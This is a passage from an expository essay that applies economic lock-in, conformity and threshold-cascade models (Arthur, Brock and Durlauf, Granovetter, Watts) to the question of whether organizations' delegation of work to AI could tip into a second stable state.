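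Railway gauge is a stronger case. The English engineer George Stephenson kept the gauge of the coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle. New lines usually copied the gauge of the lines they connected to. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although most engineers have favoured broader track.

The dispute is largely about whether lock-in is wasteful. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 plus 0.1 per earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 per earlier adopter. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next adopter, but B would have been worth 31 if all 90 adopters had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis object that B's owner could foresee this, sell below cost at first and make a profit later. Kenneth Arrow, in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, defended the model as applying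 when people have limited information about the future.

Liebowitz and Margolis therefore doubt that avoidable waste of this kind happens in practice. They also argue that economists have greatly overstated the practical importance of network externalities, the benefits that a new user brings to other users but does not take into account.

Bistability does not require one state to be worse than the other, however. Arthur's 1983 paper describes an island where the first drivers may use either side of the road. Both conventions are equally good, but once nearly everyone drives on the left, nobody wants to drive on the right. So Liebowitz and Margolis could be right about QWERTY even if such markets have two stable states. Their point about foresight matters more for early warnings, because a supplier with enough money could move a market from one stable state to the other by temporarily cutting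 prices, and the market's recovery from small disturbances would not have to slow down first.

Ulrich Witt's *"Lock-in" vs. "critical masses"* (1997) disputed a different assumption of Arthur's, that technologies start out in an empty market. As Cantner and Vannuccini explain, Witt objected that most new technologies have to displace an established one. They can do so if enough users switch together to reach a critical mass, perhaps because a person or organization coordinates the switch. In the table above, the ridge is the critical mass, and it falls from 50% to 28% as A's advantage grows from zero to 0.13.

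Witt concluded that better technologies need a smaller critical mass. However, *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters* argues that compatibility with the existing standard also matters, so a more efficient newcomer may need a larger critical mass. In *The arrival of the new*, Marengo and Zeppini let new options keep entering the urn model. In their simulations, successful innovations become established for a while, then lose out to newer ones. Cantner and Vannuccini conclude from this literature that lock-in is usually temporary.

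### Lock-in to a vendor and lock-in to AI

Technologies A and B could stand for two AI vendors, or for AI and people. Evidence about vendors is easier to find, and it shows that some customers switch quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can change models by editing one piece of text. After its launch period, a leading model version typically lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks. Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

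This happened within individual applications, so customer turnover alone does not explain it. The speed varied by type of work. In programming, a leading version's share of use halved in about nine weeks, but in translation it did not decline. Zhang and colleagues caution that OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, and they expect large companies with tested integrations to move more slowly.

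A survey cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) supports that expectation. Only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Companies mostly added vendors without dropping old ones. In the urn model, new purchases soon outweigh old ones when a market grows this fast, which helps explain how vendor shares could shift so much with so little switching.

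A lower price alone often fails to win customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the text processed through OpenRouter. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (small chunks of text), against $0.23 for open models with about 90% of their performance. The paper treats this as evidence of switching costs, though ones that can be overcome. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, emphasizes that customers will pay more for models they trust with important work. Trust seems the more likely explanation, because switching models on OpenRouter is so easy.

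Some switching costs are brief. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares what two providers charged for identical conversation histories, which only the current provider had already processed and stored. At 100,000 tokens, the new provider's first charge was about 25 times the current provider's. But the current provider would have charged even more without its stored copy, so the customer was losing a discount rather than paying a penalty for moving.

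Other switching costs can last longer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points to the formats in which models call other software and to memories of past work that are hard to export. Shared protocols make differences in format less of a problem, but switching may still become harder overall as the price of using models falls. Higher switching costs do not always strengthen lock-in, though. *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Suleymanova and Wey, 2008) models two competing firms and finds that customers are certain to get locked into one technology only when switching costs are intermediate relative to network effects.

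Switching vendors does not return work to people. A company that moves its customer service from one vendor's model to another's has not reduced its delegation share. Easy switching may even encourage delegation, because the company no longer has to worry about depending on one supplier. Shared protocols can also encourage delegation. They make it easier for a company to leave any one vendor, but each database it connects through them makes AI in general more useful to it.

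Arthur's original model fits the choice between AI and people poorly because it assumes that both options enter an empty market together, whereas people were already doing the work. If AI had been worthwhile only once many others used it, it could hardly have caught on without a large advantage of its own. The version with replacement fits better because organizations can reconsider their choice, although returning work to people may cost far more than switching from one AI model to another.

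That version can have two stable states only if f has a slope above 1 somewhere. This means that at some delegation share, a rise of one percentage point must increase the chance that an organization picks AI the next time it reconsiders by more than one point, with AI's price and quality unchanged. The Census figures on AI use cannot show whether this is so, because AI improved while more firms were adopting it.

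## When does pressure to conform give two stable levels of AI use?

Pressure to conform could make organizations respond this strongly to one another even if AI became no more useful as it spread. The first hospital to let AI schedule its operations has to defend an unusual decision if something goes wrong, and so does the last hospital to schedule them by hand. Brock and Durlauf (2001) modelled choices under this kind of pressure in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* and found that several outcomes are possible only when the pressure exceeds a certain strength.

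### From separate choices to an average

Suppose each organization either delegates a function to AI, counted as +1, or leaves it with people, counted as −1. Let m be the average of these values. Then m is −0.8 when 10% of organizations delegate, 0 when 50% do and 0.8 when 90% do.

Apart from what others do, delegating is worth h to an organization and not delegating is worth −h. Conformity adds Jm to the value of delegating and takes the same amount from the value of not delegating. If most others leave the work to people, m is negative and conformity counts against AI. Delegating is therefore better by 2(h + Jm), give or take random factors such as an enthusiastic manager or an awkward software contract. In the model these factors follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8/b, so a large b means that they matter little. The probability that an organization delegates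 is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−2b(h + Jm)))

The average choice is twice this probability minus 1, which simplifies to a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If organizations judge the average correctly, it must satisfy:

m = tanh(b(h + Jm))

As m increases, the right-hand side rises most steeply in the middle, where its slope is bJ. If bJ is 1 or less, the equation has only one solution for m, whatever h is. If bJ is above 1 and h is close enough to zero, it has three. The outer two are stable, and the one between them is the ridge. When h is far from zero in either direction, private interest outweighs conformity and only one solution remains.

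### What happens as AI improves

Organizations take time to react. If each reconsiders once a year on average, the average choice changes as follows, with time in years:

dm/dt = −m + tanh(b(h + Jm))

This is the replacement version of the urn again, with bJ and bh where that model had J and h, so the recovery rate is again 1 minus the slope of the S-shaped function. The slope of tanh is 1 minus the square of its value, and at a balance point its value is m. Since m is multiplied by bJ inside the function, the recovery rate is:

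1 − bJ(1 − m²)

Without conformity, the rate would be 1. Conformity lowers it because some organizations follow the disturbance instead of correcting it.

Take bJ = 1.5. At h = 0 the stable shares are about 7% and 93%. Now suppose that few organizations delegate and that h slowly rises because AI is improving:

| AI's private advantage, bh | Low stable share | Ridge | Recovery rate per year | Time until a disturbance halves |
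|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 50% | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| 0.10 | 10% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| 0.15 | 12% | 34% | 0.35 | 2 years |
| 0.20 | 18% | 25% | 0.13 | 5.3 years |
| 0.2075 | 21% | 21% | 0 | never, at this rate |

At the last value the low state disappears in a fold, and adoption climbs to about 96%. Recovery slows before the fold, but late, and its rate has only halved when bh reaches 0.165, four fifths of the way there. Adoption also becomes more sensitive to AI's quality and price. A tiny improvement in AI raises the share about ten times as much at bh = 0.20 as at h = 0.

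If AI becomes less attractive again, adoption returns to the low state at a lower bh than the one at which it left. As bh falls from 0.21 to zero, the share falls only from 96% to 93%. It is still 79% when bh reaches about −0.21, where the high state disappears and adoption drops to about 4%.

Adoption can rise slowly after the fold. If AI improved until bh was 0.22 and then stopped improving, adoption would take about 16 years to go from 21% to 50%, and less than four more to reach 90%. During the slow period, a modest drop in bh would still be enough to undo the rise. If bh went back to 0.15 when the share had reached 30%, the share would be below the ridge at 34% and would fall back to 12%.

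Weaker conformity can produce a steep rise and slow recovery without a second stable state. With bJ at 0.9, the share rises from 25% to 75% as bh goes from −0.1 to 0.1. Without conformity, it would rise from 45% to 55%. The recovery rate falls to 0.1 at the midpoint and then rises again, as in the pastures that declined without a jump.

### How strong conformity has to be

Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, distinguishes two kinds of random factors. Each organization's circumstances may keep changing, so that it might delegate this year and not the next. Or organizations may differ permanently, with some always having more to gain from AI than others. Physicists call a model with permanent differences a random-field model, because they first used it for magnets in which each atom has its own fixed local field. In a large population where everyone reacts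 to the average, both kinds give the same stable levels of AI use if the random factors follow the same distribution.

*Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) analyses the case where organizations permanently differ in how much they value adoption, for a wide range of distributions of those valuations. It compares the standard deviation of the valuations with the extra gain an organization gets from adopting when everyone else has adopted rather than nobody. Two stable levels can exist only if this extra gain is more than about 2.2 times the standard deviation for a logistic distribution, or 2.5 times for a normal distribution.

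In the earlier example, organizations value an AI system at $50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the values instead follow a logistic distribution, each price has a single level of use when everyone else's adoption adds less than about $22,000 to the system's value. When bJ = 1.5, everyone else's adoption adds about $33,000, two thirds of what the average organization would pay if it were the only user. Adoption then jumps from 21% to 96% when the price falls to about $64,300, and collapses only when the price goes back above about $68,800.

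Fear of standing out seems unlikely to produce an influence this large by itself. An influence of this size is more plausible if J also includes practical benefits, such as a supply of workers who know the system. The influence needed is also smaller when organizations are more alike. If the standard deviation were $5,000, an influence of about $11,000 would be enough. Industries whose firms do nearly identical work are therefore more likely to have two stable levels than an economy as a whole.

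A seller with market power could also keep adoption close to a fold. Bouchaud describes work by Jean-Pierre Nadal and colleagues on a monopolist whose customers influence one another. The most profitable price is usually just below the price at which high demand disappears, so a small, unnoticed change in the customers can make sales collapse. If an AI vendor priced its product this way, widespread use would be more fragile than it looked.

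### Chance and cascades

The two interpretations of the random factors lead to different warnings. If circumstances keep changing, enough organizations may by chance delegate at once to carry the group over the ridge before the fold. Bouchaud shows that the typical wait for this grows exponentially with group size. In the example with bh at 0.15, 100 organizations would take roughly a century to tip by chance, and 1,000 would take more than a hundred million years. A large economy would therefore stay in the low state until it was very near the fold, but a small group of government departments could leave that state earlier, when recovery had slowed only partly.

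Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, trace much confusion about warnings to this difference. Physicists usually place an abrupt transition where the two states are equally favoured, because random motion eventually moves a system to the more favoured state. The recovery rate does not approach zero at this point. In the example, the point is h = 0 and the rate is 0.61. Recovery slows down near the fold, which a system reaches only if random motion does not move it to the other state first.

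Permanent differences between organizations rule out such lucky jumps, because an organization changes its choice only if AI or other organizations' choices change. Adoption then comes in cascades, where one organization's decision leads a second to adopt, which may lead a third to adopt. On average, each adoption directly causes bJ(1 − m²) more. The recovery rate is reduced by the same amount, so the average number of organizations in a cascade is 1 divided by the recovery rate. In the example, that is 1.7 at h = 0 and 7.6 at bh = 0.20. Whether a few early adopters can lead everyone else to adopt depends on the full distribution of adoption thresholds, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied.

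Growing cascades could therefore serve as a warning. Hagstrom and Levin tested the idea on a simulated bundle of fibres that share a load. When a fibre breaks, the others carry more, and some may break too. Hagstrom and Levin fitted two curves to the average cascade size, one that grows without limit at a particular time and one that grows smoothly. The bundle failed at time 0.25. With data up to time 0.10, the smooth curve fitted better, but from 0.15 onwards the curve that predicted failure was clearly the better fit.

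They knew the correct form of the curve in advance, but nobody knows it for delegation. They also concede that similar patterns can precede gradual, reversible change, and that social data may be too scarce. For AI, a price cut could also prompt many separate adoptions at once, which would look like a cascade.

### When organizations watch only their neighbours

The discussion so far assumes that every organization responds to the average level of AI use across all organizations. This is plausible when surveys and the press report how many firms use AI, but a hospital may care mainly about other hospitals. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) goes further and assumes that firms respond less to the number of adopters around them than to the visible success of adopters that outperform them.

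The second stable level of AI use can disappear when organizations are influenced only by their neighbours. Bouchaud expects the general results to hold for most changes to the network, but reports an exception for branching networks without loops. If organizations on such a network have permanent differences that follow a bell curve, and each has only two or three neighbours, there is no jump or hysteresis, however strong the influence. Both are possible with four or more neighbours.

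Imitating only neighbours can also change how the transition happens. A few early adopters in one town barely affect a population that reacts to the average. But if organizations watch only their neighbours and their circumstances keep changing, those few can convert the organizations around them, and the cluster then grows at its edges, a process physicists call nucleation. One cluster formed by chance is enough, so the switch can begin long before the low state reaches its fold. Bouchaud suggests that governments could spread a beneficial practice this way by subsidizing it, or making it compulsory, in a few places first.

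Slowing down is a poor warning sign of nucleation, because most of the population remains firmly in the old state until the cluster reaches it. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) reports that abrupt transitions in simulated magnets with local influence happened mainly through nucleation. But the paper's neural networks recognized abrupt transitions about as well as continuous ones, so data that show where changes occur, as well as how many, may still contain some warning.

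A national adoption figure could hide tipping within separate groups. If hospitals, law firms and insurers each tipped in a different year, their combined share might rise along a smooth S-curve. To detect the tipping, an observer would have to find out who influences whom and then follow each group separately.

Influence can also be negative. A firm may gain less from AI once its rivals have it, or may win customers by advertising human service when everyone else has automated. J is then below zero, and the formula gives a recovery rate above 1, such as 2.5 when bJ = −1.5 and h = 0. There is only one stable level, and adoption returns to it faster than it would if organizations ignored one another. Conformity and competition can operate at once, so pressure to keep up with other firms does not prove that J is positive overall.

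### A test on births, phones and applause

Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for signs that people influence one another by comparing how suddenly different populations made the same change. For each population, they measured the speed of change over time and recorded the height and width of its peak. If people ignore one another, a population that is twice as varied takes twice as long to change and changes half as fast at the peak, so the height is proportional to 1/width.

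In the random-field model, influence just below the critical strength produces a different pattern. Halving the distance to the critical strength doubles the height of the peak but cuts its width to about 35%, so less of the total change falls within the peak. The height is proportional to width^(−2/3). The test is therefore whether the exponent is closer to 1 or to 0.67, and it does not require knowing how people's preferences vary.

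| Change | Sample | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Growth in mobile phones, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| End of applause after concert performances | 17 recordings | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

All three exponents are close to the prediction for strong influence. Births and phone adoption nevertheless changed smoothly in every country, so influence was below the critical strength and each had only one stable level under given conditions. Only applause sometimes exceeded the critical strength, since in two recordings it ended in under a second. Phones are the most relevant case for AI. A phone becomes more useful when other people have one, but this apparently did not create two stable levels. Michard and Bouchaud note, however, that limits on how fast companies could sell phones would have made a real jump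 look more gradual.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The test covers only five countries and assumes that outside conditions, such as the price of phones, changed equally fast in all of them. Michard and Bouchaud put the typical error in each height and width at about 20%. Errors in the widths flatten the fitted line, which could make an exponent of 1 look somewhat smaller. Bouchaud later cites an exponent of 0.55 ± 0.16 for soap sales at a Swiss online supermarket. Few people buy soap because others do, so something other than imitation may also produce low exponents.

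The test cannot give a warning for AI, because it needs adoption curves that have passed their steepest point, and business use in the United States was still speeding up in late 2026. Once adoption has passed that point in many countries or industries, the test could help show whether organizations had influenced one another. An exponent near 1 would not rule out local influence, since Michard and Bouchaud expect the exponent to move towards 1 when people react mainly to those nearby.

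### Measuring the pressure

For firms and government agencies, the three quantities would mean different things:

| Quantity | Firm | Government agency |
|---|---|---|
| h, private gain | Wages saved, minus the cost of AI, its mistakes and the legal risk | Shorter backlogs and lower costs, minus the risk of unlawful decisions |
| J, pull of others' choices | Investors' expectations, workers trained on AI, less blame for a common mistake | Precedents in other agencies, auditors who already accept AI |
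| b, similarity and predictability | High if firms do similar work with similar systems | High if agencies have similar duties and follow the same rules |

The effect of a government order can easily be mistaken for conformity among agencies. If a government tells all its agencies to use AI, h rises for all of them at once, and they adopt together even if J is zero. With J at zero, adoption would fall back if the government withdrew the order, whereas strong conformity could keep it high.

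Data on choices alone can identify bh and bJ, but not b, h and J separately. If every gain and the spread of the random factors doubled, each organization would still delegate with the same probability. The number of stable levels can still be determined, because it depends only on bh and bJ. The main difficulty is separating J from influences that reach everyone at once. Blume, Brock and colleagues reviewed the methods for doing this and concluded that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge.

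*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applications of Brock and Durlauf's model, including falling fertility, recycling and the timing of radio commercials. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of bJ for delegation to AI. Studies of whether organizations copy one another's use of AI only partly help to estimate it, because bJ also depends on how much organizations' own gains differ.

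Recent models of AI adoption mostly derive conditions for two stable states without measuring whether those conditions hold. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models AI in health care, where the two states are full and partial adoption. Both are stable if an organization's share of the benefit from everyone adopting fully is larger than its private gain from adopting partially. The model leaves out random differences between organizations, which makes two stable states easier to obtain. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* is explicitly not calibrated to any industry. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds a wide hysteresis loop, but its model includes loss of skill as well as social influence.

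*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement, but for AI systems that make the choice themselves. Five language models completed two choice experiments that people had recently taken part in. The models had consistently lower adoption thresholds than the people, meaning fewer others had to adopt before they did. In simulations based on these results, replacing even a modest share of the people with AI agents increased total adoption. Organizations that let AI choose their software might therefore adopt AI sooner. However, a lower threshold can come from a larger private gain h as well as from a stronger response to others, so these experiments do not show whether bJ would rise above 1.

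## Can a few early adopters set off delegation by all the rest?

If every organization waits for some others to go first, the result depends on how their adoption thresholds fit together. The classic analysis is about riots. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked how far a riot spreads when each person joins once enough others have, and suggested applying the same model to strikes, voting and new technologies. The conformity model derives people's reactions from random factors, whereas Granovetter starts from the thresholds themselves. Let r be the share of people who have joined so far, and F(r) the fraction whose threshold is r or less. Then:

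next round's share = F(r)

### One person in a hundred

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and after 100 rounds everyone is rioting.

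If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the original case and a lone troublemaker in this one, although the crowds are almost identical. For the same reason, widespread delegation would not show that most organizations had been keen to delegate.

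The crowd that riots has one stable state, in which everyone riots, and it ends up there however many people start. The crowd that stays calm has two stable states, one with a single rioter and one with all 100 people rioting. If two people in that crowd ever riot at the same time, a third joins, then a fourth, and so on until everyone is rioting.

A cascade does not show that a system is bistable, because it can happen in a system with only one stable state. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed similar models in the 1970s, mainly looked for all the levels at which a group could settle. Granovetter asked which level the group reaches when it starts with no adopters.

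If five people leave a full riot, one returns each round in either crowd, so the speed of recovery can't be used to tell the two crowds apart. No driver gradually weakens a stable state either, because the outcome depends on a single threshold.

Such evenly spread thresholds are fragile. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% have one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So just over half of the crowds have at most one rioter. Two industries could likewise end up with very different levels of AI use because one happened to have nobody willing to adopt second.

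### A wider spread of thresholds

Granovetter's other main example does have a fold. Suppose the average organization delegates a function to AI once 25% of the others have, and thresholds follow a bell curve around 25%. Organizations with thresholds below zero delegate even if no others do. The table shows what happens as the standard deviation grows with the average fixed. The ridge and the last column follow from Granovetter's equation.

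| Standard deviation of thresholds | Low stable share | Ridge | Part of a small disturbance left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.8% | 14% | 0.21 |
| 11.5 points | 2.5% | 11% | 0.51 |
| 12.2 points | 5.5% | 7% | 0.91 |
| 12.22 points | 6.0% | 6.4% | 0.97 |

The low stable share and the ridge meet at about 12.222 points, and just beyond that nearly everyone adopts. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological explanation for it.

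The last column is the slope of F at the low stable share, which measures how many organizations have thresholds close to that share. If few do, a handful of extra adopters hardly influences anyone, and most of the increase disappears in the next round. As the spread widens, more organizations have thresholds nearby. At the fold, each extra adopter is just enough to keep one other organization using AI.

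Recovery from a disturbance slows before the fold, but only close to it. At 11.5 points, two thirds of the way from 10 points to the fold, about half of a disturbance still disappears each round.

The average threshold is the same in every row, so a survey that measured only organizations' average willingness would miss the change. The spread could widen if, for example, AI became more useful for routine office work while new liability rules made hospitals more cautious.

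A fall in the average threshold can also remove the low state. With a standard deviation of 10 points, this happens when the average reaches about 21%. The hysteresis is large, because once nearly everyone has adopted, the average would have to rise to about 79% before the high state disappeared.

*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also finds folds and hysteresis. It refines Granovetter's model by separating people who are certain to act from those who might. It shows that widely spread thresholds can emerge when people become active through contact with others, so the spread need not be an arbitrary assumption.

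All these recovery figures assume that organizations stop using AI when the share of users falls below their threshold. If they never stop, there is no recovery to measure, but an observer could still watch for growing cascades. The average cascade, counting the first extra adopter, contains 1.3 organizations at 10 points, 2 at 11.5 and about 11 at 12.2.

### How random behaviour can make the outcome more certain

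People in Granovetter's model always act as their thresholds require. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested what happens when people sometimes don't. They simulated crowds of 100 people with thresholds drawn from the bell curve above, using a standard deviation of 12.2 points. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled, although the crowds differed only in the thresholds their members happened to draw.

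Macy and Evtushenko then made each decision probabilistic. People had a 50% chance of taking part when participation was exactly at their threshold, and the chance rose quickly above that point and fell quickly below it. They could also drop out again. On average, people departed from their thresholds only 3% of the time, but this randomness led every crowd to full participation within about 25 rounds.

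Macy and Evtushenko explain that random decisions carry a cascade across gaps in the thresholds that would otherwise stop it. A simpler explanation also applies in a large crowd, where random decisions have the same effect on the average as a wider spread of thresholds. The randomness in this experiment raises the effective standard deviation from 12.2 to about 15 points, well beyond the fold, so the crowd no longer has a low state in which to get stuck.

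An observer who interviewed every organization and learned its usual threshold could still misplace the fold, the point at which the low-delegation state disappears. A few managers trying AI on a whim each month might already have eliminated that state.

In groups of ten, random decisions reduced the typical deviation from the average outcome after 100 rounds only from 27 percentage points to 21, so outcomes were still not fully predictable. Under some conditions, too few people had low thresholds to start a cascade, but random decisions sometimes supplied the missing first participants. Whether a cascade occurred then depended partly on luck. Random decisions never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

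### When each organization watches only a few others

Granovetter assumed that everyone can see the whole crowd. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each member of a large population just a few neighbours, chosen at random. Members adopt once a certain fraction of their neighbours have.

Suppose this threshold is 18% for every organization. One adopter is then enough to persuade an organization with five neighbours (20%) but not one with six (about 17%). Organizations with up to five neighbours are therefore "vulnerable", meaning that they will adopt if a single neighbour does. One initial adopter can set off a cascade through a large network only if vulnerable organizations form a connected cluster that extends across it.

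Whether such a cluster exists depends on how many new links each link opens up. Let p(k) be the share of organizations with k neighbours, and z the average number of neighbours. A link leads more often to an organization with many neighbours, in proportion to k. If that organization adopts, it can pass its influence on through its other k − 1 links. The average number of new links is therefore:

R = (1/z) × the sum of k(k − 1)p(k) over all vulnerable organizations' values of k

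Influence can keep spreading only if R is above 1. In Watts's random networks with a threshold of 18%, R is about 1.9 when organizations have an average of three neighbours, 1.3 with five and 0.9 with six. R also falls below 1 when the average is one neighbour or fewer, because the network then consists of small separate pieces. A large cascade is possible only between these limits, a range Watts calls the cascade window. Above the upper limit, extra connections prevent large cascades because one adopter is a smaller share of each organization's neighbours.

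Even inside the window, most first adopters fail to start a large cascade. Watts ran 1,000 trials near the upper limit, on networks of 1,000 members, and only one led to a large cascade, which reached practically the whole network. Most first adopters have neighbours with too many connections to adopt because of a single adopter. In rare cases, the first adopter is connected to the vulnerable cluster. Once that cluster has adopted, better-connected organizations see several adopters among their neighbours and adopt too.

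Nothing visible beforehand distinguishes the successful first adopter from the others. Near the lower limit, by contrast, cascades come in all sizes, many small and a few large. Hagstrom and Levin suggest that cascades grow before a tipping point. An observer watching for this growth would have some chance of seeing it near the lower limit but might see almost nothing near the upper one.

Suppose AI gets cheaper, which lowers every organization's threshold. If organizations have eight neighbours on average, R is about 0.8 when the threshold is just above one seventh. When the threshold falls to one seventh, organizations with seven neighbours become vulnerable, and R jumps to about 1.5. If thresholds differed between organizations, R would rise more smoothly. In either case, once R passed 1, a small shock could end the low-adoption state, but adoption could stay near zero for years until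 the right organization happened to adopt.

Watts's networks can be stable both when nobody has adopted and when everybody has, because in neither case does anyone have a reason to switch. Watts does not let adopters switch back. This makes little difference during a cascade, because the number of adopting neighbours never falls, but it means the model cannot show how much worse AI would have to become afterwards before organizations gave it up.

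Having more first adopters makes a large cascade more likely only under some conditions. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) compared a single first adopter with ten. In a random network, ten were more likely to hit the vulnerable cluster, but they could not start a large cascade if no such cluster existed.

In networks made up of groups, ten adopters from the same close-knit group could set off widespread adoption even when members had, on average, about ten times as many neighbours as a vulnerable member could have, because the ten reinforced one another's influence on the people around them. Ten adopters scattered through the network were generally less effective. This suggests that ten hospitals in one region could do more to spread AI than ten hospitals in different countries, if hospitals need to see several examples before they follow.

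### Firms that copy their more successful neighbours

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* simulates 1,000 firms that can adopt a digital technology. In the basic set-up, each firm watches four others on average. Non-adopters grow by an average of 15% per period and adopters by 150%, but adopters' growth varies much more. A firm whose value falls too low goes bankrupt, and a new one replaces it.

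The model compares three rules for deciding whether to adopt. Under the first, each firm has a fixed chance of adopting in every period and ignores the others. Under the second, it adopts when the share of adopters among all its neighbours reaches its threshold. Under the third, it counts only neighbours worth more than itself. About 1% of firms use the technology at the start, and the average threshold is 70%.

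| How firms decide | Typical share after 100 periods | Runs with a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance, no influence | 50% | 0% |
| Copying neighbours in general | 1.2% | 0% |
| Copying more successful neighbours | 90% | 99% |

A run counts as a cascade only if at least half the firms adopt, the share rises from 10% to 50% within 45 periods, and it grows by at least two percentage points in some period. This definition excludes the slow rise in the first row, where the share took 83 periods to go from 10% to 50%.

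The paper concludes that delegation spreads because firms copy success, not because they copy what is common. However, the two copying rules also differ in how many adopters a firm needs to see. If a firm has four neighbours and a threshold of 70%, copying what is common requires three of them to be adopters, which almost never happens when 1% of firms have adopted. The success rule counts only the neighbours that are doing better than the firm, so one adopter can be enough if it is the only such neighbour.

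The paper's checks support this reading. No cascades occurred when firms had to see two successful adopters, or when the rule compared successful adopters with all neighbours.

With larger neighbourhoods, firms had typically seen more successful adopters by the time they adopted, about nine with 20 neighbours and about 25 with 50. Cascades occurred in every run with 10 to 50 neighbours and in none with 100 or more. Larger neighbourhoods also allowed a rule that required two successful adopters to produce cascades, but only with more initial adopters. At 50 neighbours, this rule needed at least 0.5% of firms to start as adopters, whereas the original success rule could start a cascade from 0.1%.

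Cascades also depended on how widely thresholds varied. On a network with four neighbours per firm and partly random links, cascades occurred in 20% of runs when every firm had a threshold of 70%, and in 99% when thresholds varied more widely around the same average. For changes of equal size, however, lowering all thresholds sometimes worked better than creating a minority of very receptive firms.

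On the same kind of network, cascades occurred in 16% of runs when the initial adopters were clustered, 47% when they were placed at random and 86% when they were the best-connected firms. Watts and Dodds found that clustering helped, but in their cascades it often took several adopters to persuade each new one. In these runs one successful neighbour could be enough, so clustered adopters mostly duplicated one another's influence.

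Under the success rule, cascades also require a large and visible advantage. In tests where adopters' growth varied less, cascades occurred in none of the runs when the technology raised average growth by half, in 8% when it doubled growth, and in 60% when it tripled growth. Since most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity, an ordinary firm is unlikely to see its neighbours growing that much faster because of AI. That could change quickly if AI became much more useful to firms that reorganize around it.

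### Adoption that cannot go back

In the basic version of this simulation, firms can never give up the technology. Adoption falls only when an adopter goes bankrupt and a firm without the technology replaces it. Surviving adopters would keep the technology even if it lost all its advantage after a cascade, so the 90% adoption at the end is not evidence of a second stable state.

Under the rule with a fixed chance of adoption, firms do not influence one another, so there is no feedback that could create two stable states. Yet half of them have adopted after 100 periods, and the share would keep rising with more time. It would not return to its old level even if the technology became useless.

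When firms could abandon the technology, cascades occurred in 55% of runs, compared with 47% when adoption was permanent. The paper does not explain what makes a firm abandon the technology or why allowing it to do so would make cascades more common. The difference may well be due to chance. If each figure comes from 250 runs, as in the paper's other tests near the point where cascades become common, the eight-point gap is less than twice its standard error.

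This result suggests that adoption can take off rapidly even if it isn't permanent. It does not show whether widespread adoption would survive if the technology lost its advantage. To test this, a modeller could let firms quit and run two populations under the same conditions, one starting with almost no adopters and the other with almost all firms having adopted. If both settled at the same level of adoption, there would be only one stable state, even if adoption had spread in a rapid cascade.

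Suppose firms gave up AI by the same success rule, when enough of their more successful neighbours worked without it. If every firm had adopted AI, none would have such a neighbour to copy, and AI use could persist even after people had become the better choice. If a few successful firms still relied on people, they could start a cascade back to human work.

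## How large a minority has tipped a group in experiments?

In the best-known experiment, about a quarter of a group was enough to overturn a convention that everyone else followed. The share needed varies widely. In another experiment, some groups kept a convention that nearly all their members had come to dislike, and groups of language models have tipped at shares from 2% to 67%. Among people, the share depends a lot on what they lose by differing from others and what they gain from the new option.

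### Naming a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner from their group, and both typed a name for the same picture of a face. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed, but never learned how large the group was.

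Every group soon settled on one name. A committed minority working for the researchers then all switched to a different name, such as "Mary", and used it until the end.

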